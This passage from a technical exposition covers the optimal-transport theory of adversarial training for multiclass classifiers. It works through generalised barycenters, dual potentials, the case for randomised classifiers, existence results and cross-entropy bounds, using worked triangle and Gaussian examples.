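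Doing this at every location gives one measure λ_A for each non-empty set A of classes. In the example, the measures for {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2} have masses 0.10 and 0.20, and those for {1}, {2} and {3} have masses 0.10, 0.05 and 0.15. These add up to 0.60, the total mass of λ.

One can then trace each part back to where it came from. Let μ_{i,A} be the part of class i that the attack moves onto λ_A. The generalised barycenter problem becomes

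min Σ_A { λ_A(X) + Σ_{i in A} C(μ_{i,A}, λ_A) }, subject to Σ_{A containing i} μ_{i,A} = μ_i for every i.

For each set A, the parts μ_{i,A} all have the same mass, and each is transported onto the whole of λ_A. Once the adversary has divided the classes, the best λ_A is therefore a classical barycenter of these parts, a fact that *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (2024) also uses. The generalised problem adds the choice of how to divide the classes among the sets.

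### The cost of gathering a group

Each of these classical problems has the multimarginal form described in the first section. For a set A of classes, the cost of a tuple of points is

c_A(x_1, …, x_K) = inf over z of Σ_{i in A} c(x_i, z).

c_A depends only on the points from classes in A. For a single class, it is 0 because the point can stay where it is. For two classes, it is the pair cost c_12 from the previous section.

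Let π_A be a plan that groups points from the classes in A. The adversary's problem is then

B\* = min Σ_A ∫ (1 + c_A) dπ_A,

where, for every i, the marginals that the plans have on class i must add up to μ_i. The 1 in the integrand is the mass that λ needs in order to cover one unit of gathered points. It stands for the one input in each group that the learner still gets right.

This becomes easier to read as a gain for the adversary. A group of |A| classes uses |A| units of data mass, and all the groups together use the total mass of 1. Substituting this into 1 − B\* gives

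value of the game = max Σ_A ∫ (|A| − 1 − c_A) dπ_A.

A group of k classes therefore forces k − 1 errors, minus the cost of gathering. When K = 2, the formula reduces to the partial transport formula with integrand 1 − c_12. A group is worth forming only if c_A < |A| − 1, and adding an otherwise unmatched input to a group is worthwhile only if it raises the gathering cost by less than 1.

Under the hard-budget cost, c_A is 0 if the ε-balls around all the points in the group share a common point, and infinite otherwise. The adversary then divides the data into groups to force as many errors as possible. Larger groups force more errors per unit of mass, with half an error for a pair and two thirds for a triple.

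### Where the attacked inputs land

An optimal attack needs to move inputs only to barycenters of at most K data points, each from a different class. If an attack moved a group of points to a common location that did not minimise their total transport cost, moving them to one that did would lower the cost without changing the mass of λ, so the attack would not be optimal.

As with classical barycenters, the location depends on the cost. Under the hard budget, any point within ε of every point in the group works, and García Trillos and colleagues suggest taking the one closest to the average.

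For a finite data set, this leaves a finite list of candidate destinations. If class i has n_i points, there are at most

(n_1 + 1)(n_2 + 1) … (n_K + 1) − 1

groups to consider, because each class contributes either one of its points or none. Three classes with ten points each give 1,330 groups. Ten classes with 100 points each give more than 10²⁰, so an algorithm for real data has to rule out most groups in advance. The optimal λ usually occupies far fewer points than this bound allows.

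### From the plans to the attack

Given optimal plans π_A, the attack follows in four steps:

1. For each tuple of points that π_A groups together, find the location z with the lowest total cost c(x_i, z) over the classes i in A.
2. Move the tuple's mass from each class in A to z. A group with only one class stays in place.
3. Collect the mass that arrives from the groups of type A. Every class in A contributes the same amount at each location, and this common amount is λ_A.
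4. Add up the parts. The attacked class measure ν_i is the sum of λ_A over all sets A that contain i, and λ is the sum over all sets.

Each ν_i has the same mass as μ_i, because the plans account for every unit of mass in each class exactly once. For the points 0, 1 and 5, the plans for {1, 2} and {3} each have mass ⅓. The steps therefore place a mass of ⅓ from each of classes 1 and 2 at ½, and leave class 3 at 5.

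### Three classes at the corners of a triangle

Suppose the triangle from the first section has sides of length 1, its classes have masses 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 instead of equal masses, and the adversary has a hard budget ε. The midpoint of each side is 0.5 from the corners at its ends, and the centre is 1/√3 ≈ 0.577 from all three corners.

If ε is below 0.5, no two classes can meet and the lowest adversarial risk is 0.

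If ε is at least 0.5 but below 1/√3, any two classes can meet but all three can't. The adversary wants to put all of its mass into pairs. Let a, b and c be the amounts in the pairs {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Using up each class requires

a + b = 0.4, a + c = 0.35, b + c = 0.25,

so a = 0.25, b = 0.15 and c = 0.10. The attack on class 1, for example, sends 0.25 to the midpoint that it shares with class 2 and 0.15 to the midpoint that it shares with class 3. At every midpoint the two classes have equal mass. The measure λ has mass 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.5, so the risk is 0.5. No attack can do better in this range, because every error uses up two units of mass and the total mass is 1.

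When ε ≥ 1/√3, the adversary can move everything to the centre. The smallest λ then has mass 0.4, the mass of class 1, and the risk is 0.6. A mass of 0.25 from each class goes into triples, another 0.10 from each of classes 1 and 2 goes into pairs, and the remaining 0.05 of class 1 is on its own.

Other masses give different results on the same triangle:

| Class masses | ε < 0.5 | 0.5 ≤ ε < 0.577 | ε ≥ 1/√3 |
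|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6, 0.25, 0.15 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The triple meeting at the centre helps the adversary only if every class makes up less than half of the data. With masses 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it adds nothing. Class 1 has just enough mass to pair with all of the other two classes, so pairs alone raise the risk to 0.5. No attack can force a higher risk, because a learner who always names class 1 is wrong exactly half the time. With masses 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, class 1 has 0.2 left over after pairing with the others, and this excess stays unmatched at every budget.

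When one class makes up at least half the total mass, the adversary shouldn't pair the two smaller classes with each other. Take the masses 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 again, and suppose the adversary moves 0.05 of class 2 and 0.05 of class 3 to the midpoint between them. Class 1 can then pair with only 0.25 of class 2 and 0.15 of class 3, which leaves 0.10 of class 1 unmatched. The mass of λ rises to 0.55, and the error falls from 0.5 to 0.45.

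Whether a soft classifier helps also depends on the masses. If the masses are 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 and only pairs of classes can meet, a hard classifier again leaves at least two classes open to attack, so its risk is at least 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.6. The best soft classifier has risk 0.5. If the masses are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the hard classifier that always predicts class 1 is already optimal.

### Pairs and triples under other costs

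Under the hard budget, pairs become possible before triples, but this order depends on the cost function. For the same triangle, if the cost is instead a power of the distance divided by τ, a pair is worth forming when its cost is less than 1, and a triple when its cost is less than 2.

| Cost per unit of mass | Pair | Triple | Pair pays if | Triple pays if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d/τ | 1/τ | 1.732/τ | τ > 1 | τ > 0.866 |
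| d²/τ | 1/(2τ) | 1/τ | τ > 0.5 | τ > 0.5 |
| d⁴/τ | 1/(8τ) | 1/(3τ) | τ > 0.125 | τ > 0.167 |

Under the fourth power of distance, pairs start to yield a gain at a lower τ than triples, as they do under the hard budget. Under squared distance, both start to yield a gain at the same τ, and the gain from a triple is always twice the gain from a pair.

Under plain distance, merging three classes can be worthwhile even when merging any two is not, so checking only pairs can miss an attack. Let τ = 0.9 and take the masses 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. Per unit of mass taken from each class, merging a pair has a transport cost of 1.11 and forces an error of 1, while merging all three has a transport cost of 1.92 and forces an error of 2. The adversary therefore gathers 0.25 of each class at the centre and leaves the rest in place. This forces an error of 0.5 at a transport cost of 0.481, for a penalised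 value of 0.019.

### One plan instead of many

The formulation by groups needs a separate plan for every non-empty set of classes, so 7 plans for three classes and 1,023 for ten. Standard multimarginal theory and software use a single plan whose K marginals must have equal mass, but the class measures usually have different masses.

García Trillos and colleagues solve this with a ghost element, the counterpart of the isolated point in the two-class problem. Their plan has K slots, and each slot holds either a labelled data point from any class or the ghost, which marks the slot as empty. Every slot has the same marginal, with half its mass spread over the whole data set according to μ and the other half on the ghost. Since no slot belongs to a particular class, the class frequencies no longer have to match.

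The cost of a filled set of slots is itself the minimum of a small generalised barycenter problem, in which each data point in the slots has mass 1/K. With three classes and a hard budget, the costs include these:

| Content of the three slots | Cost |
|---|---|
| Three ghosts | 0 |
| One data point, two ghosts | ⅓ |
| Two points from different classes that can meet, one ghost | ⅓ |
| Two points that can't meet, one ghost | ⅔ |
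| Three points from different classes that can all meet | ⅓ |
| Three points from different classes that can meet only in pairs | ½ |
| Three points from different classes, no two of which can meet | 1 |

The minimum average cost over all such plans is B\*/2. The factor of ½ appears because only half of the plan's mass is data. Kim describes the result as a nested problem in which the adversary first finds the best attack on each small set of at most K points, and then the best way to divide the whole data set into such sets.

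The ghost is necessary because the best group often contains fewer than K classes. Suppose that K = 3 and only classes 1 and 2 can meet, so the adversary wants to match equal amounts of them. A group has three slots, so it can hold equal amounts of two classes only if the ghost fills the third. A group with two points of class 1 and one of class 2 has cost ⅔ and uses a full unit of data mass. A group with one point of each class and a ghost has cost ⅓ and uses two thirds of a unit, so its cost is only ½ per unit. García Trillos and colleagues show that the ghost is unnecessary when K = 2.

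Small groups do not need more ghosts than the marginals allow, because the slots can hold several copies of the same group. With nine classes, a single copy of a pair would leave seven slots empty, but four copies fill eight slots and leave one for a ghost. The cost per unit of data is unchanged because the barycenter minimum scales in proportion to the mass. For any group size, fitting in as many full copies as possible leaves fewer than half of the slots empty. The unused ghosts can fill sets of slots by themselves at zero cost.

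To recover the attack from this single plan, one takes an optimal attack on each small set of points and averages these attacks with the plan's weights. The result must then be doubled to restore the full mass of the data. (The printed formula for the attack leaves out this factor.)

### Geometry and mass together

García Trillos and colleagues use three-point examples like the triangle to show that the positions of the data alone don't determine the optimal attack. The masses alone don't either, since the same masses give different risks in different arrangements. If classes with masses 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 lie in any order at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line and ε = 0.5, each outer class can meet only the middle one. The lowest risk is then the mass of whichever class is in the middle. On the triangle, the same masses and budget give a risk of 0.5. If only two classes are close enough to meet,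 the risk is the smaller of their masses.

Under a hard budget, a tiny change in position can also change which groups are possible. Kim and Kwon illustrate this with distances measured as the sum of the horizontal and vertical differences, so the balls are diamond-shaped. With ε = 1, three classes can all meet at the origin. If the third class moves from (−1, 0) to (−1 − 1/n, 0), it can no longer meet either of the other two, however large n is, though those two can still meet each other. If the classes are equally frequent, the lowest risk drops from ⅔ to ⅓. Under a finite cost that varies continuously with distance, a small shift changes the cost of each group only slightly, so the penalised value doesn't jump.

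García Trillos and colleagues draw points from three equally likely Gaussian classes in the plane and compute approximately optimal classifiers at several hard budgets. The classifiers become simpler as ε grows. The triangle shows the extreme case. With masses 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the learner needs soft predictions in the regions where two classes can meet, but once all three can meet at the centre, predicting class 1 everywhere is optimal.

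## Recovering a robust classifier, and when one exists

The plans π_A describe the adversary's best attack. The learner's best classifier comes from the dual of the same problem, which replaces the plans with a dual variable for every input of every class.

### The learner's dual

García Trillos and colleagues show that B\* is also the value of

sup over g_1, …, g_K of Σ_i ∫ g_i dμ_i, subject to Σ_{i in A} g_i(x_i) ≤ 1 + c_A(x_1, …, x_K)

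for every non-empty set A of classes and all inputs x_1, …, x_K. The functions g_i are the dual potentials.

For admissible potentials, Σ_i ∫ g_i dμ_i cannot exceed B\*. Integrating the constraint for each A against the plan π_A and adding up the results shows that this sum is at most the adversary's total, Σ_A ∫ (1 + c_A) dπ_A, because the marginals of the plans on class i add up to μ_i. Showing that potentials can come arbitrarily close to B\* is harder. The proof uses a minimax theorem for bounded, Lipschitz costs and then approximates all other costs from below.

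The potential g_i(x) is a lower bound on the sum of the probability that the classifier gives to class i after the adversary moves x and the cost of that move. For a single class, c_A is 0, so no potential can exceed 1. If the adversary can move a group of inputs to the same point at no cost, their potentials sum to at most 1, because the classifier's probabilities at that point sum to 1. If bringing them together has a positive cost, the sum can exceed 1.

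In the earlier example, class 1 has mass 0.6 at position 0, class 2 has mass 0.4 at position 1, and the cost is squared distance. Then c_12 = ½, so the learner maximises 0.6g_1 + 0.4g_2 subject to g_1 ≤ 1, g_2 ≤ 1 and g_1 + g_2 ≤ 1.5. The maximum is at g_1 = 1 and g_2 = ½, which gives B\* = 0.8 and the same penalised value as before, 0.2.

### From potentials to a classifier

To honour the guarantee g_i(x), the classifier must give class i a probability of at least g_i(x) − c(x, z) at every location z. The smallest probabilities that honour all the guarantees are

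f_i(z) = max{ 0, sup over x of { g_i(x) − c(x, z) } },

where x runs over the support of μ_i, the smallest closed set that holds all of the mass of class i.

These probabilities never add up to more than 1. At a given z, let A be the set of classes with f_i(z) > 0, and pick any input x_i from each of them. By the constraint for A,

Σ_{i in A} [g_i(x_i) − c(x_i, z)] ≤ 1 + c_A − Σ_{i in A} c(x_i, z) ≤ 1,

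because c_A is the cost of gathering the inputs at the cheapest location, and z can't be cheaper than that. If the probabilities add up to less than 1, the learner can give the rest to any class without raising the risk.

By construction, f_i(z) + c(x, z) ≥ g_i(x) for every x in the support and every z. Averaging this over any attack ν gives

B(f, ν) + C(μ, ν) ≥ Σ_i ∫ g_i dμ_i.

If the potentials are optimal, the right-hand side is B\*, so no attack on f has a payoff above 1 − B\*. Against an optimal attack ν̂, every classifier has a payoff of at least 1 − B\*, so f and ν̂ form a saddle point. If the potentials satisfy the constraints but aren't optimal, the same inequality still limits the worst-case payoff of their classifier to at most 1 − Σ_i ∫ g_i dμ_i.

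In the example, the formula gives f_1(z) = 1 − z² and f_2(z) = max{0, ½ − (1 − z)²} for z between 0 and 1. They add up to 1 at the midpoint, where the adversary wants the classes to meet, and to less than 1 elsewhere. Giving the remainder to class 2 produces the optimal soft classifier from the section on unequal masses.

The supremum in the formula is a c-transform of g_i. A second c-transform leads back from the classifier to potentials:

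g_i'(x) = inf over z of { f_i(z) + c(x, z) }.

The new potentials also satisfy the constraints and are at least as large as the old ones, so applying both transforms never makes a solution worse. Under the hard-budget cost, the first transform takes the largest value of g_i within distance ε of z, and the second takes the smallest value of f_i within distance ε of x.

### A corrected formula

The published version of the recovery formula contained an error, which García Trillos and colleagues corrected in a revised preprint. It had the maximum with 0 inside the supremum:

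sup over x of { max(g_i(x), 0) − c(x, z) }.

This expression can be negative, so it may not always define a classifier. In the example, it gives class 2 a "probability" of ½ − 1 = −½ at position 0. Under the hard-budget cost, the expression is −∞ wherever no input of class i lies within distance ε.

Taking the maximum outside the supremum repairs the formula and keeps the rest of the proof valid. The change can only raise f_i, so the classifier still satisfies every guarantee. The sum of the f_i is still at most 1, because only classes with positive values contribute and the constraint for that set of classes bounds their total. The inner maximum is no longer needed, because an input with a negative potential contributes at most 0 in either version.

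### Why the learner may need to randomise

Return to the triangle with three equally frequent classes, and suppose that any two classes can meet but all three can't. The constraints that matter are

g_1 + g_2 ≤ 1, g_1 + g_3 ≤ 1 and g_2 + g_3 ≤ 1.

Adding them gives g_1 + g_2 + g_3 ≤ 3/2, so B\* = ½, and only g_1 = g_2 = g_3 = ½ reaches this value. The recovery formula then gives the half-and-half classifier described earlier, whose adversarial risk is ½.

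A hard classifier assigns only the probabilities 0 and 1, so under the hard budget its guarantees are also 0 or 1. Two guarantees of 1 would violate a constraint, so a hard classifier can protect only one class, which gives the risk of ⅔ found earlier.

García Trillos and colleagues also argue that no hard classifier can be part of a saddle point here. In one step, they assume that an optimal attack leaves the attacked classes separate, so that the learner could relabel them without error. But an optimal attack on a hard classifier may make the classes overlap. The conclusion is still correct, because with a saddle point both orders of play would have the same value, and for hard classifiers the values are ⅔ and ½.

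Other arrangements give smaller gaps or none. Suppose five equally heavy inputs lie at the corners of a regular pentagon, with classes 1, 2, 1, 2 and 3 in order, and an attack can move two inputs to the same point only if they are neighbours. A hard classifier can protect at most two of the inputs, while a soft one can guarantee all five a ½ chance of correct classification.

| Arrangement, with equal masses | Best soft classifier | Best hard classifier |
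|---|---|---|
| Triangle, only pairs can meet | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| Pentagon, only neighbours can meet | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Three classes in a row, only neighbours can meet | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Triangle, all three can meet | 0.667 | 0.667 |

The triangle and the pentagon have a gap because their conflicts form an odd cycle. Three classes in a row form no cycle, and the learner gives up the middle class. When all three classes of the triangle can meet at a single point, the constraint g_1 + g_2 + g_3 ≤ 1 replaces the three pairwise constraints, and protecting just one class is optimal.

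### Why two classes don't need it

With two classes, every conflict links an input of class 1 to one of class 2, so the conflict graph is bipartite and has no odd cycles. For finite data and a hard budget, the learner's dual is a linear programme with 0 ≤ g ≤ 1 for every input and g_1(x) + g_2(x') ≤ 1 for every conflict. Such a programme has an optimal solution at a corner of its feasible region, meaning a point that isn't halfway between two other feasible points.

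If some potentials in a solution lie strictly between 0 and 1, we can raise the fractional ones in class 1 by a small amount and lower the fractional ones in class 2 by the same amount. If a conflict constraint holds with equality and one of its potentials is fractional, the other is too, so their sum doesn't change. The opposite shift is also feasible, so the original solution is halfway between two feasible solutions and isn't a corner. Every corner therefore has only whole-number potentials, which give a hard classifier.

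This argument also requires the right-hand sides of the constraints to be integers. In the example with squared distance, the constraint is g_1 + g_2 ≤ 1.5 and the optimum is (1, ½), so hard classifiers fail there even though the graph is bipartite.

For distributions that aren't finite, a random threshold can also turn an optimal soft classifier into an optimal hard one. Let f be an optimal soft classifier, draw t uniformly between 0 and 1, and assign class 1 wherever f_1 ≥ t. An adversary with a hard budget can cause an error on a class 1 input if f_1 < t at some point within the budget, which has probability 1 − inf f_1, where the infimum is over those points. It can cause an error on a class 2 input if f_1 ≥ t at some point within the budget, which has probability sup f_1. These probabilities are the worst-case losses of f on the two inputs, so the average risk of the thresholded classifiers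 equals the risk of f. None of them can have lower risk than f, so almost every threshold gives an optimal hard classifier.

A single threshold no longer works with three classes. At a midpoint of the triangle, two classes have probability ½ each, so a threshold below ½ selects both and one above ½ selects neither.

### Mixed equilibria and the order of play

In game theory, a mixed strategy is a random choice among moves, and a mixed equilibrium is a saddle point in mixed strategies. A soft classifier f amounts to a mixed strategy of hard ones. Drawing a hard classifier from f takes one random number, uniform between 0 and 1, which is used at every location. At each location z, the hard classifier divides the interval from 0 to 1 into pieces of lengths f_1(z), …, f_K(z) and assigns the class whose piece contains the number. It therefore assigns class i at z with probability f_i(z), and because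 the loss is linear, its expected loss under any fixed attack equals that of f.

The adversary gains nothing by randomising further, because a mixture of attacks is itself an attack, with a transport cost no higher than their average. A saddle point between a soft classifier and an attacked distribution is therefore a mixed equilibrium. Meunier and colleagues proved in 2021 that the game between randomised classifiers and randomised attackers has the same value whichever side moves first, so approximate equilibria exist. When the learner is unrestricted, the transport approach constructs an exact equilibrium.

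The order of play therefore does not matter for soft classifiers under the technical conditions below. As noted earlier, it also does not matter for hard classifiers when there are two classes and a hard budget in Euclidean space.

The risk also depends on what the adversary knows about the random draw. If it knows only the probabilities, the learner in the triangle achieves a risk of ½. If it sees which hard classifier the learner has drawn, it can attack that classifier directly, and the risk is at least ⅔ for every draw. Drawing a new classifier for each query doesn't help against an adversary who can resubmit the same altered input until an error occurs. At a midpoint, ten independent attempts produce at least one error with probability 99.9%.

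### Suprema over balls

The recovery theorem assumes that f is measurable, and this assumption can matter. A probability measure assigns mass only to measurable sets. In a metric space these are usually the Borel sets, which are built from open sets by countable unions, countable intersections and complements. Suppose a hard classifier gives the wrong label for class i on a Borel set F. A closed-ball adversary can then cause an error at every x within distance ε of some point of F. The set of such x is the projection of a Borel set of pairs (x, z), where z is in F and within ε of x. A result of Luzin and Sierpiński implies that this projection need not be Borel, so the expected loss under attack may be undefined even for an ordinary classifier.

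The problem disappears if every move must be strictly shorter than ε. The set of vulnerable inputs is then always open, because it is a union of open balls around the points of F. *On the Existence of Solutions to Adversarial Training in Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2023) compares three models of the adversary. The last column of the table gives the lowest risk for two equally frequent classes at positions 0 and 1 when ε = ½.

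| Model | What the adversary may do | Is the expected loss defined? | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ball | Move each input by less than ε | Yes | 0 |
| Closed-ball | Move each input by at most ε | Only after enlarging the class of measurable sets | ½ |
| Distributional | Replace μ by ν at cost C(μ, ν) | Yes | ½ |

For the closed-ball model, the enlarged class is the universal σ-algebra. It contains every set that, for each σ-finite Borel measure, differs from some Borel set only by a subset of a set of measure zero. The vulnerable sets belong to this class, so each μ_i extends to them. The extension is unnecessary in the distributional model, which only involves integrals of Borel functions against Borel measures.

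The open-ball and closed-ball values differ at no more than countably many budgets. The closed-ball adversary with budget ε is at least as strong as the open-ball adversary with the same budget, but no stronger than the open-ball adversary with any larger budget. The open-ball value never falls as the budget grows, so it can jump at only countably many budgets, and the two values agree at all others. Wherever they agree, an optimal classifier for closed balls is also optimal for open balls. In the table's example, the values differ only at ε = ½.

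### The existence theorems

Even when the risk is well defined, there might be no classifier that minimizes it. For two classes in Euclidean space, Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, and also Pydi and Jog, showed that the closed-ball problem has a universally measurable solution. Frank and Niles-Weed later found Borel solutions. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray proved that a solution exists for two classes in the open-ball model at every budget.

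In 2023, García Trillos and colleagues proved that Borel solutions exist for any number of classes in all three models, though the open-ball result covers only budgets at which the open-ball and closed-ball values are equal. For the distributional model, they also proved that a saddle point exists. The cost c must be symmetric, lower semicontinuous (it can't jump upwards in a limit), and 0 when an input doesn't move. It must also satisfy a compactness condition, under which moves of bounded cost from a bounded set of inputs can't escape to infinity. The hard-budget cost meets these conditions in Euclidean space.

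The hard budget is difficult because the best potentials can be discontinuous. Take the earlier example in which class 1 is uniform on [0, 1], class 2 is a point mass at 0 and ε = ¼. The learner should set g_2 to 1 at 0, which forces g_1 to be 0 on [0, ½], and set g_1 to 1 beyond ½. This gives B\* = ¾. Continuous potentials can get arbitrarily close to ¾ but can't reach it.

The 2023 proof replaces c by a sequence of continuous costs that increase to c. For each continuous cost, the recovery formula gives a Borel classifier, and a suitable limit of these classifiers solves the original problem. If the classifiers oscillate, the upper limits of their class probabilities, taken separately for each class, can add up to more than 1. One way to avoid this is to average the potentials along the sequence so that they converge almost everywhere, average the classifiers with the same weights, and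 take the lower limit for each class. These lower limits add up to at most 1 and still satisfy the limiting guarantees.

### Adversarial training as a penalty on the boundary

With a hard budget and two classes, the adversarial risk splits exactly into the ordinary risk and a penalty. The worst loss on a class 1 input x is

1 − inf f_1 = [1 − f_1(x)] + [f_1(x) − inf f_1],

where the infimum runs over the ball of radius ε around x. On a class 2 input, the worst loss is f_1(x) + [sup f_1 − f_1(x)]. Hence

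adversarial risk = ordinary risk + ε · TV_ε(f_1),

with

TV_ε(f_1) = (1/ε) { ∫ [f_1(x) − inf f_1] dμ_1(x) + ∫ [sup f_1 − f_1(x)] dμ_2(x) }.

Bungert and Schmitt (2026), in *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation*, call this functional the adversarial total variation. It measures how much a function varies, and is not the total variation distance between two distributions. The functional is nonlocal because its value at x depends on f_1 throughout a ball. For a hard classifier, the penalty ε · TV_ε is the mass of correctly classified inputs that the adversary can push across the decision boundary.

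If f_1 is smooth and ε is small, f_1(x) − inf f_1 is about ε times the length of the gradient of f_1, so TV_ε is close to the ordinary total variation, weighted by the density of the data. For a hard classifier, TV_ε approaches the length of the boundary, weighted by the same density, as ε shrinks. For the earlier Gaussian classes N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1) with the boundary at 0, the risk rises from 15.9% to 30.9% at ε = 0.5, so TV_ε is 0.150/0.5 = 0.30. It is 0.254 at ε = 0.1 and approaches 0.242, the density of the data at the boundary, as ε goes to 0.

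Adversarial training therefore favours short boundaries in places with little data. This helps explain why the best boundaries between the wide and the narrow Gaussian moved outwards as the budget grew. With more classes, the penalty becomes Σ_i ∫ [f_i(x) − inf f_i] dμ_i(x). It can account for all of the adversarial risk, as in the triangle, where the best soft classifier makes no ordinary errors but still has a risk of ½.

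### What the dual of the penalty adds

The penalty contains a supremum, so it may not be differentiable. Bungert and Schmitt point out that practitioners usually differentiate through the worst attack anyway. Danskin's theorem justifies this only if each input has a unique worst attack, which they consider too strong an assumption for most real problems. They use subgradients instead. A subgradient of a convex function at a point is the slope of a linear function that touches the convex function there and never lies above it.

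For two classes and continuous f_1 that vanishes at infinity, they write TV_ε as a maximum over pairs of random walks, one for each class. Each walk gives, for every x, a probability distribution on the closed ball around x. The idea is that the largest value of a continuous function on a ball is also its largest average under any probability distribution on that ball. In terms of the game, a random walk is a randomised attack that specifies where the mass at x goes. If the walks carry μ_1 and μ_2 to ν_1 and ν_2, the formula becomes

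ε · TV_ε(f_1) = max over ν_1, ν_2 of ∫ f_1 d(μ_1 − ν_1 + ν_2 − μ_2).

A maximising pair of walks always exists in this setting, and each pair gives a subgradient of the penalty. The slope of the ordinary risk with respect to f_1 is μ_2 − μ_1. Adding the subgradient gives ν_2 − ν_1, the difference between the two attacked classes. To lower the adversarial risk, the learner should raise f_1 where class 1 has more attacked mass and lower it where class 2 has more, as the Bayes classifier for the attacked data does.

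Bungert and Schmitt also treat bounded functions that need not be continuous, including hard classifiers. For these, they replace suprema by essential suprema, which ignore sets of measure zero, and require the walks to have densities. The supremum over such walks usually has no maximiser. For example, f_1(z) = z on a short interval is largest at the right-hand end, but a density can't put all its mass on one point. Subgradients then lie in a larger space, and the paper describes them only as limits. In image denoising, similar dual formulas led to provably convergent algorithms. Bungert and Schmitt suggest that the same approach could work for adversarial training and present their results as a first step towards it.

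### Several optimal classifiers

Under the hard-budget cost, there is often more than one optimal classifier. A classifier's values don't matter at locations more than ε from all the data. For example, if two equally frequent classes lie at positions 0 and 4 and ε = 1, a boundary anywhere strictly between 1 and 3 gives zero risk. In the triangle example, the learner can give class 1 any probability from ½ to 1 in the region that only class 1 can reach, because the adversary can move class 1's data to a shared region, where class 1 gets probability ½.

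The optimal potentials can also be non-unique. If two equally frequent classes lie at 0 and 1 and ε = ½, the only binding constraint is g_1 + g_2 ≤ 1, and every nonnegative pair with g_1 + g_2 = 1 is optimal. The learner can always answer "class 1", always answer "class 2", or toss a coin, with a risk of ½ in each case. If class 1 has mass 0.6 instead, the only optimum is g_1 = 1 and g_2 = 0.

The hard budget makes such ties common because all moves within ε have the same transport cost. The adversary may also have many optimal attacks, since it can move an input anywhere in its ball if that input can't be made to coincide with one from another class. Every optimal classifier forms a saddle point with every optimal attack, so it must be a Bayes classifier for each attacked distribution. This determines its label at almost every point where some optimal attack gives one class strictly more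 mass than the others. For the Gaussians N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1) with ε < 1, this determines the classifier almost everywhere. Smooth transport costs can make the potentials unique in more general cases.

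## Cross-entropy and other loss functions

The dual potentials and the barycenter problem so far assume the 0-1 loss. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is −log f_i(x) for an input x of class i, where log is the natural logarithm. Because −log v ≥ 1 − v, the lowest adversarial risk under the 0-1 loss is also a lower bound on the adversarial risk under cross-entropy. Classifiers can seldom attain or even approach this bound.

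Suppose again that class 1 has mass 0.6 at position 0, class 2 has mass 0.4 at position 1, and the adversary has a hard budget of ½. The adversary moves everything to the midpoint. Under the 0-1 loss, the learner does best by always answering "class 1", with a risk of 0.4. Under cross-entropy, the same classifier has infinite loss because it gives class 2 probability 0. The learner now does best by giving the classes probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, with a loss of −0.6 log 0.6 − 0.4 log 0.4 = 0.673. Changing the loss therefore requires recomputing both the bound and the optimal classifier.

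### The dual for convex losses

For each input x of class i, the learner chooses a bound h_i(x) such that the loss after any move, minus the cost of the move, is at most h_i(x). The worst-case payoff is then at most Σ_i ∫ h_i dμ_i, so the learner tries to make the bounds small.

To keep its promises at a location z, the learner needs probabilities v with ℓ(v, i) ≤ h_i(x_i) + c(x_i, z) for every class i and every input x_i of that class. If the loss is convex in v, a minimax theorem says that such a v exists exactly when no weighted average of these conditions rules it out. García Trillos and García Trillos prove that the value of the game is

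inf over h_1, …, h_K of Σ_i ∫ h_i dμ_i, subject to Σ_i m_i h_i(x_i) ≥ ℓ\*(m) − min over z of Σ_i m_i c(x_i, z)

for all inputs x_1, …, x_K and all weights m_i ≥ 0 that add up to 1. Here ℓ\*(m) is the lowest expected loss on a mixture in which class i has share m_i. (They write the theorem with −h_i as the potentials.) The theorem also requires some v with finite loss for every class, and the same conditions on the cost as in the 0-1 case.

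For the 0-1 loss, ℓ\*(m) = 1 − max_i m_i, and only mixtures with equal shares matter. Setting g_i = 1 − h_i then recovers the earlier dual. For cross-entropy, ℓ\*(m) is the entropy −Σ_i m_i log m_i, and unequal mixtures matter too.

The hard budget makes the cross-entropy problem simpler. Put ψ_i(x) = exp(−h_i(x)), which is the probability of the correct class that the learner guarantees at x. The problem becomes

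minimise −Σ_i ∫ log ψ_i dμ_i, subject to Σ_{i in A} ψ_i(x_i) ≤ 1 for every group of inputs that can meet.

These are the same constraints as for the 0-1 loss, which minimises 1 − Σ_i ∫ ψ_i dμ_i instead.

For two classes, Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues derived this convex problem for discrete data from the conflict graph in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021), though García Trillos and García Trillos later wrote that, to their knowledge, earlier work in this framework had covered only the 0-1 loss. The 2021 paper also solves the case of two Gaussians with equal covariances, where the optimal attack is the same as for the 0-1 loss. For N(−1, 1) and N(1, 1), the lowest cross-entropy is about 0.36 without an attack, 0.58 at ε = 0.5 and 0.69 from ε = 1 on. The best classifier's log-odds at x are 2(1 − ε)x, so it becomes less confident as ε grows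 towards 1.

### How loose the 0-1 bound is

Under a hard budget, the lowest 0-1 risk r can be converted into a tighter lower bound on cross-entropy than r itself. Any classifier's guaranteed probability averages at most 1 − r over the data. By Jensen's inequality, the average of −log of this probability is at least −log of its average, so the cross-entropy is at least −log(1 − r). The table compares this bound with the exact value for the triangle and for three classes in a row.

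| Classes | 0-1 bound r | −log(1 − r) | Exact cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle, equal masses, only pairs can meet | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Triangle, equal masses, all three can meet | 0.667 | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| Triangle, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, only pairs can meet | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Triangle, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, all three can meet | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.030 |
| Triangle, 0.6, 0.25, 0.15, only pairs can meet | 0.4 | 0.511 | 0.673 |
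| Triangle, 0.6, 0.25, 0.15, all three can meet | 0.4 | 0.511 | 0.938 |
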